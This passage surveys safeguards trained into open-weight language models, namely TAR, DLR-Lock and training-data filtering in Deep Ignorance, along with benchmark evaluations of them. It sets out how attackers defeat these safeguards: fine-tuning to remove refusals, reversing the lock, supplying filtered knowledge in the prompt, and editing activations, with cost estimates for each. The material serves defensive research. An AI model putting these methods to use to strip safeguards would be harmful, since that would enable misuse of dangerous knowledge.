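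Christiano and colleagues also describe 2024 work by Goldwasser and others on repairing a suspect model's answers using only queries. The method works for functions that are close to linear or to simple polynomials, so it is far from working on language models.

The most practical approach might be for independent auditors to inspect the model before the developer obfuscates it. They could test the ordinary weights, then either watch the developer run the obfuscator with random numbers the auditors supply or check a proof that the obfuscated file came from the model they tested. Users would have to trust the auditors, who would have to keep the weights secret. These checks would stop the developer from adding a backdoor during obfuscation, but the auditors could still miss one trained into the original weights.

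## 2024–2026: safeguards trained into open weights

Nobody can yet make a large language model tamper-proof, so most research on open-weight safety assumes that the attacker can read and change every weight. A developer can still try to make the weights hard to retrain, or keep dangerous knowledge out of them. Both approaches are possible today and take far less computation than obfuscation, but neither comes with a proof that attacks must fail.

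### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which puts a simulated attacker inside the training process:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as trained refusal.
2. Copy it and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how dangerous the copy has become, then adjust the original's weights so that the next attacked copy will be less dangerous.
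4. In the same adjustment, train the original on harmless text so that it keeps its general ability.
5. Repeat, 750 times in the experiments on dangerous knowledge.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

a × L_tamper(attack(θ)) + b × L_ordinary(θ)

averaged over many simulated attacks. L_tamper is low when the attacked copy is still useless for harm, L_ordinary is low when the original still works well, and a and b set the balance between them. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps of the attack. To avoid this, TAR treats the attacker's changes as a fixed amount added to the weights.

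When Tamirisa and colleagues used an L_tamper that rewarded large errors in the attacked copy, the errors were enormous for the first few steps of each simulated attack, but the attacker then recovered. They had more success with an L_tamper that rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words. This version held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

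"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related expert knowledge that is not itself hazardous, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR model after attacks | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
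|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

No earlier method came close to TAR on biosecurity, where attacks brought the others back above 61%. TAR helped less with refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that some types of attack still worked better than others, and thought future work could easily fix this.

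Later evaluations were much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their 2025 comparison, partly because two outside teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues then used TamperBench to test the published TAR model, scoring its answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully compliant and useful). Under the worst attack, the undefended model scored 0.88 and the TAR model 0.76. But TAR had cut the model's score on a hard general test from about 45% to 18% before any attack, so some of that small improvement may reflect lost capability. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it slightly reduced the average harm score for one and had no effect on the other two.

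TAR was an attempt to make refusals and the suppression of knowledge survive retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it holds up "across a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks". A claim that a safeguard meets this definition is hard to refute, because anyone can answer a successful new attack by saying that the tested range should have been broader. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their 26 attacks after these broke earlier versions of TAR. This is sensible engineering, but it is close to the cycle of breaks and repairs that Barak called fuzzy security.

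### Using training to prevent training

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more basic reason why such defences struggle. The defender has to use training to find weights that resist training, and the attacker can use the same tools.

They illustrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They tried to train it towards weights that would be harder to train further, while keeping its outputs the same. No run succeeded, though they tested 29 strengths of this training objective at three training speeds. Rescaling a network's neurons can produce such weights without changing its behaviour, but an attacker can detect and reverse the rescaling. The result is only suggestive, because the network was tiny and the experiment did not test TAR itself.

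Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple therefore changed the model's structure instead of searching for special weights. Their method, DLR-Lock, exploits a difference between running a network and training it. To run a network, a computer can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. To train it, the computer has to keep every layer's results to calculate how each weight should change. A very deep network can therefore need little memory to run but a lot to train.

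DLR-Lock applies this to the MLP blocks, which process each token separately and contain a large share of a language model's weights. It replaces each block with a stack of about 140 thin layers that has roughly the same number of weights in total. Each layer makes a small change to the list of numbers h that represents the token:

h_new = h + αUσ(V norm(h))

V compresses the list to a much shorter one, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to full length. The number α scales the change, and norm adjusts the overall size of h. In one 8-billion-parameter model, h has 4,096 numbers and the compressed list has 128. Running the stack requires storing only the current h, but ordinary training has to store about 3 × 4,096 numbers for each of 143 layers, or 1.8 million per token for every block.

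To make the locked model, the developer first trains each stack to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the stacks together so that the whole model's predictions match the original's.

### What the lock costs honest users

The locked models lost some ability. Sakamoto and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on general knowledge (MMLU) and on choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions (HellaSwag):

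| Model size | MMLU, original | MMLU, locked | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 40.3% | 36.8% | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.4% | 48.5% | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | 73.0% | 58.1% | 74.9% | 70.1% |

Sakamoto and colleagues say DLR-Lock preserves the original model's capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a 15-point loss on MMLU. They attribute the loss to giving the largest model no more imitation training than the smaller ones and to not having Qwen3's original training text. Both explanations are plausible. Tripling the second stage of training for the smallest model removed its remaining loss on one test of predicting text. Locking also did less damage to models they had trained themselves and then locked using the same training text. But those models scored close to chance on MMLU even before locking, so this result can't show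 whether a developer could avoid the loss of knowledge.

The locked model is also slower to run. With specially written software, the 8-billion-parameter version took 1.22 times as long as the original to read prompts of 32,768 tokens, and 2.35 times as long for prompts of 1,024. Using a stack of only 17 layers reduces the slowdown to 2–9%, but also makes training less expensive for an attacker.

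### A lock that someone could prove broken

Sakamoto and colleagues define what a lock must achieve. Let f be the original model and g the locked one. C(f → p) is the number of GPU-hours that the cheapest possible method needs to bring f up to performance p on a new task. The lock has strength κ if

C(g → p) ≥ κ × C(f → p)

for every task and every p, and if g is almost as good as f to begin with. The attacker knows exactly how the lock works but has much less computing power than it would take to train a comparable model or distil one from g's answers.

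Under this definition, a single task that the locked model can learn with nine times the original resources would refute a claim that κ is 10. Experiments can't establish κ, though, because there may always be an untried method that needs fewer resources.

The measured burden on an attacker varies widely. When Sakamoto and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, the original reached the locked model's best result with about a fifth of the text. An attacker also has to recalculate intermediate results to save memory, so the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation in total. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed 13.3 times as much, but the models they had trained themselves needed only three to four times as much. The difference in running time was much larger, a factor of 109 for the smallest Qwen3 model, though they measured this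 with unoptimised software and say it overstates the real difference.

Sakamoto and colleagues also trained their own models on a collection of unsafe answers. The locked models needed about two to three times as much text as the originals to reach the same result, and this gap shrank as the models grew. The locked models also took 17 to 39 times as long to reach their best results. The researchers measured how well the models predicted unsafe answers but did not check whether the models would write such answers.

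The weakest result was on a simple task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The locked model needed almost the same number of training steps as the original, so training was 15 to 29 times slower only because each step took longer. Sakamoto and colleagues think this is because the task requires little change to the MLP blocks. Removing refusals may also require little change, since a few examples can be enough. If so, a job that costs $10 on the original model would cost $150 to $290 on the locked one, which might deter a curious hobbyist but few people with a serious purpose.

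Another of their experiments casts doubt on part of the explanation for why the lock works. They varied the depth of the stacks from 142 layers down to one, and all the versions stalled at about the same result when trained on Wikipedia text. Depth increases memory use and running time, but it doesn't seem to cause the poorer results, which probably come from replacing the original blocks with something different, however shallow.

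### When one attacker unlocks it for everyone

Sakamoto and colleagues also tested attackers who designed their methods around the lock. Some left the stacks alone and trained only other parts of the model. This was faster than training the whole locked model but gave a worse result, because it changed so little of the model. It was still far slower than training the original, because the training calculation has to pass back through every stack.

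A more serious threat is an attacker who converts the stacks back into ordinary blocks. For the smallest model, this took about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, slightly more than locking it had taken and about 50 times as many as one ordinary fine-tuning run. An attacker without the text the developer used for locking got worse results for the same computation. The recovered model was still improving when the experiment ended, so a full recovery would take more computation.

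Even so, a GPU that performs 400 trillion operations a second could do that much work in a little over five hours. Larger models would take much longer, but only one person has to do the conversion. κ is defined by comparing the work required for single adaptations, so it doesn't account for what happens afterwards. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that one attacker could recover an unlocked model and distribute it to other attackers, which is the "break once, break everywhere" problem of disc encryption.

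DLR-Lock therefore resembles copy protection that aims only to delay attackers, but a short delay is much less useful for a dangerous model than for a newly released game. Training a locked model also takes more computing resources for everyone, including a hospital that wants to adapt the model to its own notes. The lock is mainly a way to prevent adaptation of any kind. It protects refusals only when removing them requires training, so it does not stop an attacker who suppresses them by changing the model's activations as it runs.

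### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) took the opposite approach and left the model easy to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues filtered its training text so that it would never learn certain facts about biological threats. An attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than recover it.

"Deep Ignorance" used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms were kept. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

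O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on these questions, so they removed the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that presented each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the second test, and they showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

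The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is meant to scramble a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

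In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost around $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think getting good training data would be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble. This seems right for the first attacker, but that person could share the data or the retrained model.

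An attacker can also get around the filter without any training, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular scientific abstract to hand but would struggle with otherwise. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could also read it, so the model may add little. It could add more if the hard part is combining many documents or applying them to a practical problem.

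O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This training gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

With filtering, developers don't need to hide the weights or protect refusals on the filtered subject, and people can still adapt the model. O'Brien and colleagues give no formal security definition, but their claim covers a stated amount of training on a stated subject, and they released the models so that others can test it. The claim also has a better foundation than a count of failed attacks, because nobody can extract a fact that the weights don't contain. However, a model could still infer the missing fact from others that the filter let through.

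### How well the claims hold up in 2026

Designers of these defences have usually chosen their own attacks and metrics, which makes their results hard to compare. TamperBench addresses this by searching for the best settings for each attack on each model. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for every combination of 21 models and nine types of tampering, and counted an attack only if the model kept most of its general ability. Every model's harm score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, so users could weaken them by accident.

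Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models. Four defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both chat models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability and still left average scores of at least 0.70. Tuning the defences more carefully helped against a deliberately weakened attack, lowering the score from 0.56 to 0.07 in the best case. Against a full-strength attack, harm scores were at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

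These experiments covered only refusals, so they don't show whether data filtering works. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues find that filtering seems to work best when a developer removes an entire scientific or engineering field. It has worked poorly for some narrow scientific topics, and for toxic language and willingness to comply with harmful requests, which depend less on specific facts. One attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, since the two use much of the same knowledge. This uncertainty matters for models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer tried to limit its hacking ability before release.

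The evidence for filtering also comes from a small group of researchers. Stephen Casper helped lead *Deep Ignorance* and is an author of TamperBench, and both he and Kyle O'Brien are authors of the review. They have been open about the method's failures, but TAR also looked much stronger in its designers' tests than it did later. DLR-Lock is newer still, and the main evidence for it comes from the team that built it. A public contest like WhibOx, using models that lack or lock away some harmless piece of knowledge, would be a fairly cheap way to test how long either method withstands people trying to break it.
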